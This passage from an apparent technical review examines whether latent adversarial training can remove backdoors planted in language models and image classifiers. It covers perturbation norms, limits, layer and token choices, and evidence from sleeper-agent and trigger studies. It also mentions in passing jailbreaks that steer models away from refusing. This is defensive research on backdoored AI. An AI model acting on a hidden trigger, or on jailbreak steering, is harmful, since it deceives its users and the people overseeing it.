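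Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They used gradient descent to find a direction that carries information about the order of the names in one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. Patching along the direction nevertheless reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that provably cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. They even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers,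 so the search didn't depend on a mechanism the model had learned there.

Patching the residual stream gave better results. Patching along a direction found there made the model favour the wrong name on average, even after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components do not read. They argue that residual stream patches are less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers have computed at a position passes through the residual stream, so none of it can bypass the patch. Casper and colleagues also perturb the residual stream in their language models, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Makelov and colleagues copied values from real prompts, while a LAT adversary can choose values that no prompt produces.

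Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They saw a dormant pathway as a fact about how a network represents information, and thought confirmed examples would be interesting discoveries. They also thought the evidence from real models was weak. The MLP patch changed GPT-2's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the directions might not work on other pairs.

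Wu and colleagues also objected to the toy network, arguing that the test for illusions would wrongly reject the direction along $h_3$, because removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves a patch that raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, brings the output to 5, so the counterexample doesn't work.

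The dispute over the word matters little for backdoors. Neither side denies that a patch can change the toy network's output through a unit that no input activates, and a defender who blocks only that unit leaves any backdoor in place.

### Perturbed states that diverge from natural ones

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common ways of intervening on activations. All three produced states that differed from the model's natural states more than those states differ from one another. They call such a divergence harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that stays inactive on natural inputs. Whether a divergence does harm also depends on what the researcher is trying to show.

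One worked example from Grant and colleagues closely resembles a trigger shift. A small network separates two classes of inputs, which we can think of as triggered and plain. Each of the two triggered inputs activates a different hidden unit, and a third unit is inactive on all natural inputs. They averaged the activations of each class, took the difference, and added it to the plain inputs. Both plain inputs switched to the triggered class, but one did so only through the third unit. So if a trigger works differently on different prompts, even an average shift computed from the real trigger can produce the triggered behavior through a mechanism the trigger doesn't use.

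They also tried penalising the distance between intervened states and natural ones. In a small synthetic network, lower divergence was associated with better accuracy on held-out classes. They warn that states close to natural ones may still activate hidden pathways.

Language models, too, can produce the same behaviour from different internal states. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, much as it does when steered away from refusing. But adding examples moved its activations further from the steered ones. Training the model to resist the steering vector might therefore give it no protection against the examples.

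Different perturbations can produce similar activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares several methods of training steering vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt. The methods that add a vector at every layer learned vectors with little similarity to one another, even at layers where the resulting activations were close to those the prompt produces. So when an adversary perturbs several layers at once, its perturbation at one layer may poorly match the shift the trigger causes there, but this does not prove that the model is in the wrong state, which can only be checked by comparing the states themselves.

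### Blocking one route after another

A perturbation that differs from the trigger shift can still be useful in training, provided the repair changes something that the adversary's state and the trigger's state have in common. In the earlier example where the upper layers used only the sum of two activations, any repair that made one state safe also made every other state with the same sum safe. In the copying network, the dormant unit has its own connection to the output, so a developer can cut that connection without changing the one the trigger uses.

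LAT also continues after the first repair. Once the developer has disconnected $h_2$, an adversary with a limit of 4 can still raise the output to 5 by pushing on $h_3$, the unit that the trigger uses, so the next repair has to deal with that unit. If the limit is 2, the adversary's attacks all fail once $h_2$ is disconnected, and training has nothing left to correct.

The adversary's route doesn't matter if all four premises of the coverage argument are true. But the usual evidence for the third premise, that the model behaves well throughout *S*, is that the adversary no longer succeeds. A commenter on Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* raised this concern, suggesting that training might move a model away from easily identified deceptive circuits but not from deception itself. This is more likely when the adversary is weaker.

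There is less direct evidence that this happens with backdoors. Casper and colleagues found that some configurations of LAT made a planted backdoor in Llama-2-7b-chat more entrenched, as one might expect if training had blocked the wrong route. But random perturbations and attacks on token embeddings sometimes had the same effect, so the adversary's choice of route need not be the cause.

Only the bypassing version of the objection holds up, and it is a reason to distrust a particular kind of evidence, but it does not refute the coverage argument. It is strongest when ε is smaller than the trigger shift. The trigger's state may then lie outside *S*, and further rounds of training are not guaranteed to make the adversary use the backdoor's own route.

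## How the norm and size of a perturbation decide what is covered

Whether the trigger's state lies within the adversary's reach depends on how large the trigger shift is, and that depends on how one measures size. LAT papers usually measure it with one of three norms. For a perturbation with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$, they are

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

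The ball of radius ε contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. Under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, the adversary can change a single activation by ε, but the norms differ in how far it can move many activations at once. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and ε is 6. An L1 adversary that changes one activation by 6 can't change any others, and if it spreads the change evenly, each activation moves by about 0.0015. An L2 adversary can move every activation by about 0.09. An L∞ adversary can move every activation by the full 6, for a Euclidean length of 384.

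The same trigger shift can therefore be large under one norm and small under another, as two invented shifts show.

| Trigger shift | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation changes by 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All 4,096 activations change by 0.5 | 2,048 | 32 | 0.5 |

An L∞ limit of 1 covers only the second shift, and an L1 limit of 20 covers only the first. An L2 limit of 32 covers both, but it also lets the adversary change any single activation by up to 32.

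The norm also affects which perturbation the adversary finds. If ε is small, the loss is close to linear within the ball, so the best attack depends only on the gradient. An L2 adversary moves along the gradient. An L∞ adversary changes every activation by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, while an L1 adversary puts all of ε on the activation with the steepest gradient. An L1 adversary might therefore reproduce a trigger that works through one activation, but it is poorly suited to a trigger that works through thousands.

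### One very large activation

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn proposed that the adversary should alter only some of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, and should not change any of them too much. A change of +5 would be fine, but +10<sup>9</sup> would not. The limit on each activation is an L∞ limit, and it prompted the objection that small changes cannot reproduce a large jump in the one activation that registers the factors of RSA-2048.

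The commenter who raised this suggested a "modification budget" instead, which the adversary could use for a few large changes or many small ones. This amounts to an L1 limit. The commenter also mentioned L2 as an alternative, and suggested counting changes to later layers more heavily against the budget.

If the activation jumps by 12, ε has to be at least 12 to cover the jump under any of the three norms. But an L∞ limit of 12 also lets the adversary change every other activation by 12, which would probably wreck any model's output. Under an L1 limit of 12, an adversary that makes the jump can't change any other activation. With the L1 limit, *S* can therefore contain the trigger's state (premise 2 of the coverage argument) without making it nearly impossible for the model to behave well throughout *S* (premise 3).

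Jermyn agreed with the objection and wanted to derive the cap from the model's weights. In a network with *k* layers of *N* neurons, activations cannot grow much beyond $N^k$ if inputs and weights are of order 1. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, $N^k$ is more than 10<sup>115</sup>, so this cap would exclude almost nothing. Jermyn noted that multiplying together the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weight matrix gives a tighter bound.

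Strictly, the bound needs singular values, which measure how far a matrix can stretch a vector. A two-by-two matrix with 100 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere has no eigenvalue except zero, but it turns (0, 1) into (100, 0). *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the correct version for ReLU networks, a simple and common type. If $\delta^{(l)}$ is the change in activations at layer *l* and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of that layer's weights $W^{(l)}$, then

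$$\|\delta^{(l)}\|_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(W^{(l)}) \, \|\delta^{(l-1)}\|_2$$

If each of 32 layers has a largest singular value of 2, a change could grow by a factor of up to 4 billion. Real changes grow far less because they rarely line up with the direction each layer stretches most.

Transformers need a different calculation. Each layer normalises its input, so it can add only a bounded amount to the residual stream. One can therefore compute from the weights a radius *R* that no state exceeds. Any two states are at most 2*R* apart, so an L2 limit of 2*R* would cover every possible trigger. But this limit is too large to train against, because it would also let the adversary replace the state for a question about Paris with the state for a question about Rome, and the model would be right to answer about Rome.

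Jermyn also liked the idea of making the adversary weigh the size of its changes against the damage they do. One way to write this is

$$\max_{\delta} \; \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda \|\delta\|\Big]$$

where λ sets the price of a larger change. The adversary can then make a very large change if it raises the loss enough. Suppose training brings this maximum down to *c*. The trigger shift Δ(*x*) is one of the perturbations the maximum ranges over, so

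$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_t)),\, y\big) \le c + \lambda\|\Delta(x)\|$$

This limits the loss for a trigger shift of any size, but the limit weakens as the shift grows. As with the coverage argument, the guarantee requires the true maximum, which a gradient search may not find.

Jermyn expected an adversary that is too strong to be easy to notice, because the model would keep failing however long it trained. One could start with tight limits on the adversary and relax them as the model improves. An adversary that is too weak is much harder to notice, because its attacks fail whether or not the backdoor is gone.

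### Activations that vary by different amounts

The three norms weight all activations equally, but some activations vary far more than others. Suppose a layer has three activations, whose standard deviations on clean data (ordinary prompts without the trigger) are 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and the adversary's perturbation can have an L2 norm of at most 3.

Suppose a trigger raises the first activation by 12. This is only 1.2 standard deviations, so ordinary prompts often produce changes as large. But the ball excludes the shift because its length, 12, is greater than the ball's radius. The same ball lets the adversary change the second activation by 3, which is 30 standard deviations and probably unlike any change an ordinary prompt produces.

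An obvious remedy is to divide each change by the activation's standard deviation $\sigma_j$ before measuring its length:

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2} \le 3$$

This reverses both results. The trigger shift now has size 1.2 and fits inside the ball, while the adversary can change the second activation by at most 0.3.

Suppose a different trigger works by adding 4 to the third activation, which is almost zero on clean data. That increase is 400 standard deviations, but the rescaled ball allows a change of only 0.03.

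| Change | Euclidean length | Size after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger raises the first activation by 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
| The adversary raises the second activation by 3 | 3 | 30 |
| A trigger raises the third activation by 4 | 4 | 400 |

The unscaled ball also excludes the third change, but increasing its radius from 3 to 4 would include it. The rescaled ball would need a radius of 400, which would let the adversary change the first activation by 4,000. This is a particular problem for backdoors because they are inactive on clean data by design. An activation that responds only to the trigger will hardly vary in the data that a defender uses to compute the standard deviations.

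Casper and colleagues tried a distance of this kind, using the standard deviations within each batch of training data. They added a minimum, α, so that the adversary could still change neurons whose activations vary little. Their printed formula applies α to the perturbation itself, but they presumably meant it as a minimum for the standard deviations. If we treat any standard deviation below 2 in the invented layer as 2, an adversary with a radius of 3 can change the three activations by up to 30, 6 and 6, so the ball covers both triggers. But it also allows changes of 60 actual standard deviations in the second activation and 600 in the third.

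In their experiments on images and text, Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between the standard and normalised distances. This is weak evidence that the choice of distance doesn't matter for coverage, since they compared how well the trained models performed, not how far the triggers moved the activations. The results could look alike because both balls contained the triggers' states or because neither did. They also clipped the perturbed activations under both distances, which may have reduced any difference.

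Rescaling each activation separately ignores correlations. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 10 but almost always rise and fall together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Raising one by 10 and lowering the other by 10 is an ordinary change for each, but it changes their difference by 200 standard deviations. Whitening accounts for correlations by rescaling along the directions in which the data vary, which principal component analysis (PCA) identifies.

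Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitened perturbations in an appendix, on the task of making a model forget Harry Potter. The model forgot less than it did with ordinary perturbations. When given a summary of the books, it scored 0.119 for familiarity with the series, compared with 0.039 for the ordinary method. However, its general abilities declined less. They had also switched to a form of training that updates only small added matrices, so whitening may not fully explain these differences.

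They speculated that unlearning may be especially well suited to this kind of scaling. They ran the PCA on activations for Harry Potter text and for generic rewrites of it, so the data included the directions separating the two. A defender facing an unknown trigger has no triggered prompts to include in the PCA. If the trigger moves the activations in a direction where clean activations barely vary, whitening will shrink the perturbations allowed in that direction, as it would for the silent neuron.

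### Clipping to the clean range

Casper and colleagues describe their clipping range as the minimum and maximum "across all neurons in the current batch", which could mean one range for the whole layer or one for each neuron. In the invented layer, the first activation might range from −30 to 30 on clean data and the third from −0.03 to 0.03. The adversary could then raise the third activation by 4 if the whole layer shares one range, but not if each neuron has its own, however large ε is.

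Research on image classifiers suggests that this risk is real. *MM-BD* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, reports that backdoors produce abnormally large activations in some neurons of each layer. To suppress a backdoor, it caps every neuron's activation as low as possible without hurting performance on a small set of clean images. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) chooses the caps to limit the classifier's margins, meaning how far the top class's score can exceed the others. It reports better results than competing methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

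If capping the activations stops a backdoor, the trigger's state must lie outside the caps. An adversary limited to the same caps during training could never reach that state. So although capping can protect a running model, applying the same caps to the adversary can leave the model untrained on the state the trigger causes.

Both methods look for bounds tighter than clean performance requires or than the natural range of clean activations, so a trigger's state could exceed the bounds and still lie within that range. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found that triggers shift the distribution of activations away from the clean one, but the two distributions can still overlap. The evidence comes from image classifiers. In a language model's residual stream, a trigger might produce an unusual combination of individually normal activations, which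 clipping each one separately would not prevent.

### How researchers choose the limit

Researchers mostly choose ε, the limit on a perturbation's size, by trial and error. Casper and colleagues found it hard to choose ε on principle, so they ran each method with several values and compared the trade-offs between robustness and ordinary performance. When they compared layers of a text classifier, they set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' norm, which allowed larger perturbations in layers with larger activations.

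Sheshadri and colleagues set a separate L2 limit on the perturbation at each layer they attacked. In one unlearning experiment, the adversary was so strong at an earlier layer that the model failed to unlearn until they reduced the limit.

Researchers who planted a backdoor can use the trigger to test each value of ε. A defender can measure only ordinary performance and resistance to known attacks, and cannot tell from either whether ε is larger than the shift the trigger causes.

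Recent work still uses fixed perturbation limits. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as a baseline, with an L2 limit of 6.0. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2.0 for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Activation sizes differ between models, so the same radius can disturb one model seriously and another only slightly.

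*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) chose its perturbation radius on one model, Qwen3-8B, and reused it on others. Increasing the radius steadily reduced the success rate of attacks on the trained model, but the gains clearly diminished beyond 1. The paper concludes that the exact value matters little within the useful range. That may be true of the attacks it measured, but a similar plateau would be poor evidence about an unknown trigger. If the trigger shifts activations by a distance of 12, a developer who sees little improvement between radius 1 and 2 may stop long before the perturbations are large enough to reach the state the trigger causes.

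The number of steps and the learning rate, rather than the stated radius, may limit the perturbation. *Trusted Model Environment* takes 8 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If the perturbation starts at zero and each step changes every activation by at most the learning rate, as in methods that use only the sign of the gradient, no activation can change by more than 0.008. In a layer of width 4,096, the perturbation at one token position then has an L2 norm of at most about 0.5, well below the radius of 2.0. For the 16 steps in *Sparse Autoencoders*, the corresponding maximum is about 1.0, against a limit of 6.0. Steps proportional to the gradient could be larger or smaller.

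The size limit can also apply either to each token position separately or to the whole prompt. Taken literally, the formula in Sheshadri and colleagues' paper limits the perturbation to the activations at all positions together. If a limit of 6 applied separately to each of 100 positions, the perturbation's total length could reach 60. Comparing the limit ε with a measured trigger shift therefore requires knowing which convention the training used and how long the perturbations actually were.

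Zeng and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation δ. Their published algorithm starts with δ at zero and repeatedly subtracts the gradient multiplied by a learning rate, with no projection step. The final size of δ depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the steepness of the loss. Zeng and colleagues chose enough steps for δ to converge.

Without a limit, premise 3 cannot hold, so the coverage argument does not explain why the method works. The method relies instead on triggers shifting different prompts in similar directions.

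### Alternatives to a fixed radius

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) has a formula for the limit at layer *l* of a classifier with *L* layers:

$$\epsilon_c^{(l)} = \beta^{L-l}\big(\epsilon + \Delta\epsilon \cdot |\tau - \bar{s}_c|\big)$$

The part in brackets varies with the class *c*, depending on how far the class's score $\bar{s}_c$ is from a threshold τ. The factor in front varies with depth. If β is 0.9 and the network has 32 layers, the limit at layer 8 is about 8% of the limit at the last layer. This lets the developer treat layers differently but requires choosing ε, Δε, τ and β, none of which is tied to the size of a trigger shift.

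*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains models on normalised random perturbations instead of searching for adversarial ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along the trigger shift is typically about 1/64 of its length, so a random perturbation would typically have to be nearly 800 units long to move the state 12 units along that shift. This kind of training may make a model more stable in general, but its perturbations are unlikely to come near the state a particular trigger causes.

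A more radical alternative is to limit a perturbation's effect instead of its norm. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, wanted models to answer equally well however a user phrases a request. They took 100 requests with ten paraphrases each and measured how far each paraphrase moved the last token's state in the middle of Llama-2-13b-chat. The paraphrases that led to the worst answers tended to be further from the original, although the correlation between distance and loss of quality was only 0.36.

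They therefore built an adversary that makes the perturbation as long as possible while barely changing the loss on the reference answer:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le m$$

Here $J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the losses without and with the perturbation, and *m* is the allowed change. Projection cannot enforce this constraint, so the algorithm uses a penalty whose weight rises when the change in loss exceeds *m* and falls otherwise. Fu and Barez tried margins of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the perturbation kept growing during the search with all three. With the loosest margin, the penalty's weight fell steadily, which suggests that the perturbations were getting longer while staying within the margin. A perturbation's length is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

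Their constraint would not work for removing backdoors. A trigger that makes a model write vulnerable code greatly raises the loss on safe code, so the constraint would exclude the state the defender wants to reach. A defender would have to limit some other effect, perhaps how garbled the output becomes.

Minimal-norm attacks, which researchers have used on backdoored image classifiers, also don't require a radius chosen in advance, because they search for the smallest perturbation that produces the planted answer. But that perturbation need not change the activations the way the trigger does, as the three-unit copying network showed.

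## How the choice of layer and token position changes the state reached

A backdoored model first detects its trigger and then acts on it at a different depth. An adversary that perturbs an early layer therefore has a different task from one that perturbs a late layer, even if both perturbations have the same size limit.

### Before and after the model recognises the trigger

If the trigger is a three-word phrase, the state in the first layers mostly holds separate information about each word, and the model has not yet computed whether the words form the trigger. An adversary that perturbs these layers has to imitate all three words well enough for later layers to combine them. This is easier than guessing the phrase, because the adversary can use vectors that don't correspond to any token. But if changing one word's state has no effect until the other two are right, gradients can't guide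 the search.

Once the model has recognised the trigger phrase, its state contains a signal that the trigger is present. This signal is Jermyn's switch, which *Latent Adversarial Training* places somewhere in the middle of the model. An adversary that attacks there can set the signal directly, without imitating the words.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find where the Gaperon models recognise Latin triggers that switch their output to French or German. They copied the activations at one layer and position from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. The signal formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model it formed within the first 12.5%, which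 would be by layer 4 if the model has 32 layers. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception, since its signal reached the last token only around layer 12. All of these triggers are fixed strings, and a trigger that depends on a prompt's meaning would probably take more layers to recognise.

The signal may be easier to use at some later layers than at others. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many directions, only a few of them active at once. They added single directions to English prompts without the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best direction at layer 15 produced French up to 95% of the time. The best direction at layer 26 produced it 5% or 28% of the time, depending on the autoencoder's training data. However, the directions found at layer 26 were also worse at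 distinguishing triggered prompts from others, so the autoencoders may have missed the right one.

Antoun and colleagues also found many directions that identify the trigger almost perfectly but have little effect on the output. These directions are part of the trigger shift, but an adversary need not reproduce them because moving along them barely affects its loss. An adversary could therefore find the switch and still produce a perturbation quite unlike the full trigger shift.

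### Near the output

Jermyn wanted to keep the adversary away from the last few layers. If the goal is a language model that never writes the word "kill", an adversary that controls the final layer can always force the word by pushing the activations towards it. Jermyn hoped that interpretability tools could check these layers instead, as long as the number of them doesn't grow with the size of the model.

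The final layer is simple enough to work out exactly. Leaving aside normalisation, the model scores each token by multiplying the final state by that token's weight vector. Let $w_b$ be the vector for the first token of a bad answer and $w_g$ the vector for the first token of a good one. The most that an adversary with an L2 limit of ε can add to the bad token's lead is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} (w_b - w_g)\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|w_b - w_g\|_2$$

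and it does so by moving along $w_b - w_g$. Nothing in this formula refers to the backdoor. The attack would add just as much to the bad token's lead in a model with the same output weights and no backdoor. The developer can defeat it by training the model to prefer the good token more strongly on ordinary prompts, which need not change what the model does when it sees the trigger.

Late layers are also a poor place to compare an adversary's perturbation with the trigger shift. If both make the model begin its answer with "Sure", both must raise the score of "Sure", so the two shifts will probably look somewhat alike at the last layer even if unrelated computations produced them.

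### When the trigger adds tokens

Most triggers add token positions, but a perturbation can only change the states at existing ones. A made-up model with three layers shows why this matters. Each position stores a tag (1 for the trigger token, 0 for any other token) and a total that starts at 0. In each of layers 2 and 3, the last position adds the largest tag from any earlier position to its total. The model writes vulnerable code if that total reaches 2.

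The clean prompt is "login page", and the triggered prompt has one extra token in front.

| Total at the last position | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the adversary may perturb only the last position, after layer 1. The trigger hasn't changed anything there yet, because its whole effect is still in the extra token. The adversary can still succeed by setting the total to 2. The developer might respond by making the model reset the total to 0 at the start of layer 2. This defeats the adversary, but the trigger still works, because the last position then reads the tag in layer 2 and again in layer 3.

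An adversary allowed to perturb every position can do better by setting the tag of "login" to 1. The later layers will read that tag twice, exactly as they would read the trigger's. Making the model ignore tags in response would also remove the backdoor. An adversary restricted to the last position can also match the trigger if it attacks after layer 3, where the trigger produces a total of 2.

However, that match covers only the first token of the answer. Each answer token passes through all three layers and can read the trigger's tag. If the prompt has no trigger, the second answer token has no tag to read, so its total stays at 0 and the model goes back to writing safe code. A real model would probably switch back less abruptly, because an answer that begins badly tends to continue badly and later layers can read the perturbed state.

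The coverage argument's first premise, that the trigger acts only through the attacked activations, can therefore fail at the prompt positions as well as at the answer positions. It fails whenever the adversary may perturb only some prompt positions and later layers read the trigger from the others. Including the trigger's own positions among the attacked activations fixes this, but the triggered state then has more rows than any state the adversary can reach from the clean prompt, so the second premise fails.

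The sleeper agent's year trigger adds no tokens, so prompts with and without it are the same length. Lasnier and colleagues kept the lengths equal by giving their fake phrases as many tokens as the real ones. A defender doesn't know the trigger's length, but could insert filler text of various lengths into the training prompts to give the adversary extra positions to perturb. The filler could probably go anywhere, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's place in the prompt hardly affects a backdoored model's response.

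Some evidence suggests that the missing positions matter in real models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found distinctive patterns in the attention heads of backdoored models when a trigger is present. The Hacker News (2026) describes a "double triangle" pattern in which the model attends to the trigger in isolation. If the model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt, much of that processing happens at positions a clean prompt doesn't have.

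### Attacking several layers

In the made-up model, an adversary that perturbs the last position after both layer 2 and layer 3 can add 1 each time. The total then matches the triggered run at both depths, because each perturbation replaces one reading of the missing token. With large enough limits, an adversary that perturbs every layer at every prompt and answer position could reproduce the trigger's effect on every position the two runs share. An adversary that perturbs four of 32 layers can correct the state at only four depths.

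This partly repairs the first premise, and how much it leaves open depends mainly on the lowest attacked layer. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of their backdoored models, with a separate limit for each layer and only at the prompt positions. In the first four layers, answer tokens can still read the trigger in a way the adversary cannot imitate. If the trigger's signal has only just formed by layer 4, as in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the answer tokens may have little to read in those layers. If the lowest attacked layer were layer 20, they could read a fully formed signal in many layers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* attacks the embedding layer and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. This also covers the lowest layers, but the attack still cannot supply missing tokens.

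Attacking more layers enlarges the set of perturbations, which makes it harder to make the model safe against all of them. Layer 28 is also close enough to the output that a strong perturbation there may produce the bad answer regardless of the perturbations at earlier layers. The separate limits restrict this, but they don't make the earlier perturbations resemble the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and after some experimenting they settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. Attacking several layers might work better because it covers the trigger's state better, or because it makes the adversary stronger.

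### The layers researchers choose

Researchers have mostly chosen layers by trying them out.

| Work | Task | Where the adversary acts | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Text generation | Layer 4 of 32 | Sweep over layers |
| Casper and colleagues | Text classification | Layer 3 of 24 | Sweep over layers |
| Casper and colleagues | Image classification | After the last residual block | Sweep over layers |
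| Sheshadri and colleagues | Backdoor removal | Layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Trials of different combinations |
| Zeng and colleagues | Backdoor removal | Layer 9 of 32 | Consistent trigger shifts there, and a sweep |

Casper and colleagues chose the layers that gave both good ordinary performance and good robustness. They report that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, which is a practical problem because, as with the size limit, a defender without the trigger can't check robustness to it. In the text generation experiments, Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, the vectors attention uses to decide which positions to read and what to copy from them, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked best.

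Their image classifier fits Jermyn's rule poorly. The adversary perturbed activations after the last residual block, leaving only an averaging step and the final classification layer. It could push the model towards a wrong class almost directly, but training against it still removed backdoors better than training against pixel attacks did. So an attack near the output can be useful in training, even though its success is weak evidence about the state the trigger causes.

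Work on resisting jailbreaks gives a reason to avoid very late layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains a small correction to the activations at a chosen layer and finds that the correction is ineffective there. The paper attributes this to the attack having already spread through many layers, which makes it harder for a small correction to remove.

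Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on backdoors. They applied their whole method separately at each layer from 1 to 31 in each of their eight backdoored models. They counted a layer as successful if the attack success rate, measured by searching the answers for keywords, fell below 25% within 15 epochs of training. The best layers varied between models, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked well. This is roughly what we would expect if recognition is complete by those layers and the output is still many layers away.

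The sweep is a limited guide to other backdoors. Seven of the eight models are versions of Llama-2-7b, so they are far from independent tests. The researchers also used the real triggers to score each layer, and reported their main results on the same eight models, using layer 9. And the sweep measured how quickly the backdoor faded, not how closely the perturbation matched the trigger's state.

### Perturbing only the last few tokens

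Zeng and colleagues perturbed only the last five token positions, using a separate vector for each. They reasoned that a model that writes one token at a time depends most on the states of the last few tokens. They also varied the number of positions at layer 9, with the same 25% threshold and 15 epochs, and found that perturbing 5 to 9 positions worked for every backdoor they tested. The triggers were 2 to 60 tokens long, so the perturbation doesn't seem to need one position for each trigger token. This suggests that it doesn't work by rebuilding the trigger word by word.

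Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with one that searches for actual tokens to append to the prompt and trains the model against them. They tested both methods on two models with a 12-token trigger, which came at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other. The table gives the keyword-based attack success rate with the trigger present.

| Trigger's place | Before training | 12 searched tokens at the end | Layer-9 perturbation at the end |
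|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 90.83% | 6.55% | 5.00% |
| Start of the prompt | 90.00% | 79.16% | 8.33% |

The token search worked only when it was given the right position, and it took more than 20 hours per model, while the layer-9 method took about 6 minutes. One explanation is that by layer 9, attention has already carried the trigger's signal from the start of the prompt to the end, where the adversary can imitate it. But the results would look the same if the perturbation pushed the model towards compliance through a different mechanism and the repair happened to block the trigger too.

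Perturbing only the last token may be too narrow. *Low-Rank Defense* found that correcting the final token's state alone did not stop adversarial suffixes, because the attack's effect spread from nearby positions. Correcting a wider window of positions worked better.

### Noise and optimised activations in image classifiers

Image classifiers make it possible to test many layers cheaply. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, added random noise to hidden activations instead of searching for an attack. For a simple type of network, they showed that the vector of class scores has the form

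$$s(x;\sigma) = \sigma\,u + e(x;\sigma)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, *u* depends on the network and the random draw but not on the image *x*, and *e* stays within a fixed bound. When σ is large enough, the first term decides the prediction and the image no longer matters. Clean classifiers then spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored ones mostly predicted the class the attacker had planted.

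Ren and colleagues also added the noise to one layer at a time in ten ResNet-18 classifiers. Noise in the early layers concentrated the predictions on a few classes, and noise in deeper layers spread them out more. But in backdoored models, the predictions stayed concentrated on the backdoor's target class at every layer. Random noise strong enough to obscure the image is unlikely to resemble the effect of a trigger, which leaves most of the image intact. An adversarial perturbation at any layer may therefore produce the target class while leaving the model in a state far from the one the trigger causes. The concentration on the target class was weaker in vision transformers, where the predictions spread out again as the noise grew, so it may not carry over to language models.

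*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to the Rayan AI Contest, in which teams had to tell backdoored image classifiers from clean ones. For each class, this team ran clean images through the first part of the network, then changed the activations over 100 optimisation steps to maximise the classifier's confidence in that class. If one class reached unusually high confidence compared with the rest, they labelled the model as backdoored. They tried every layer and got the best results from an early one, the first block of the first stage.

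A plausible reason is that an early change passes through almost the entire network, including any shortcut to the planted class. Near the output, every class is easy to reach, so the planted one would stand out less. Nafisi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their entry identified 78% of the models correctly, compared with about 60% for MM-BD, the method they built on. But they also changed the starting point of the search, the image size and the statistical test, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the choice of layer.

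## Comparisons with true trigger activations in image classifiers

Much of the work that compares perturbations with true trigger shifts uses image classifiers, where the backdoor makes the model assign any picture containing the trigger to a target class chosen by the attacker. Whether a perturbation matches the trigger shift depends partly on the measure used.

### Measures of match

The most common measure is cosine similarity. For a perturbation δ and a trigger shift Δ, it is

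$$\cos(\delta, \Delta) = \frac{\delta \cdot \Delta}{\|\delta\|_2 \, \|\Delta\|_2}$$

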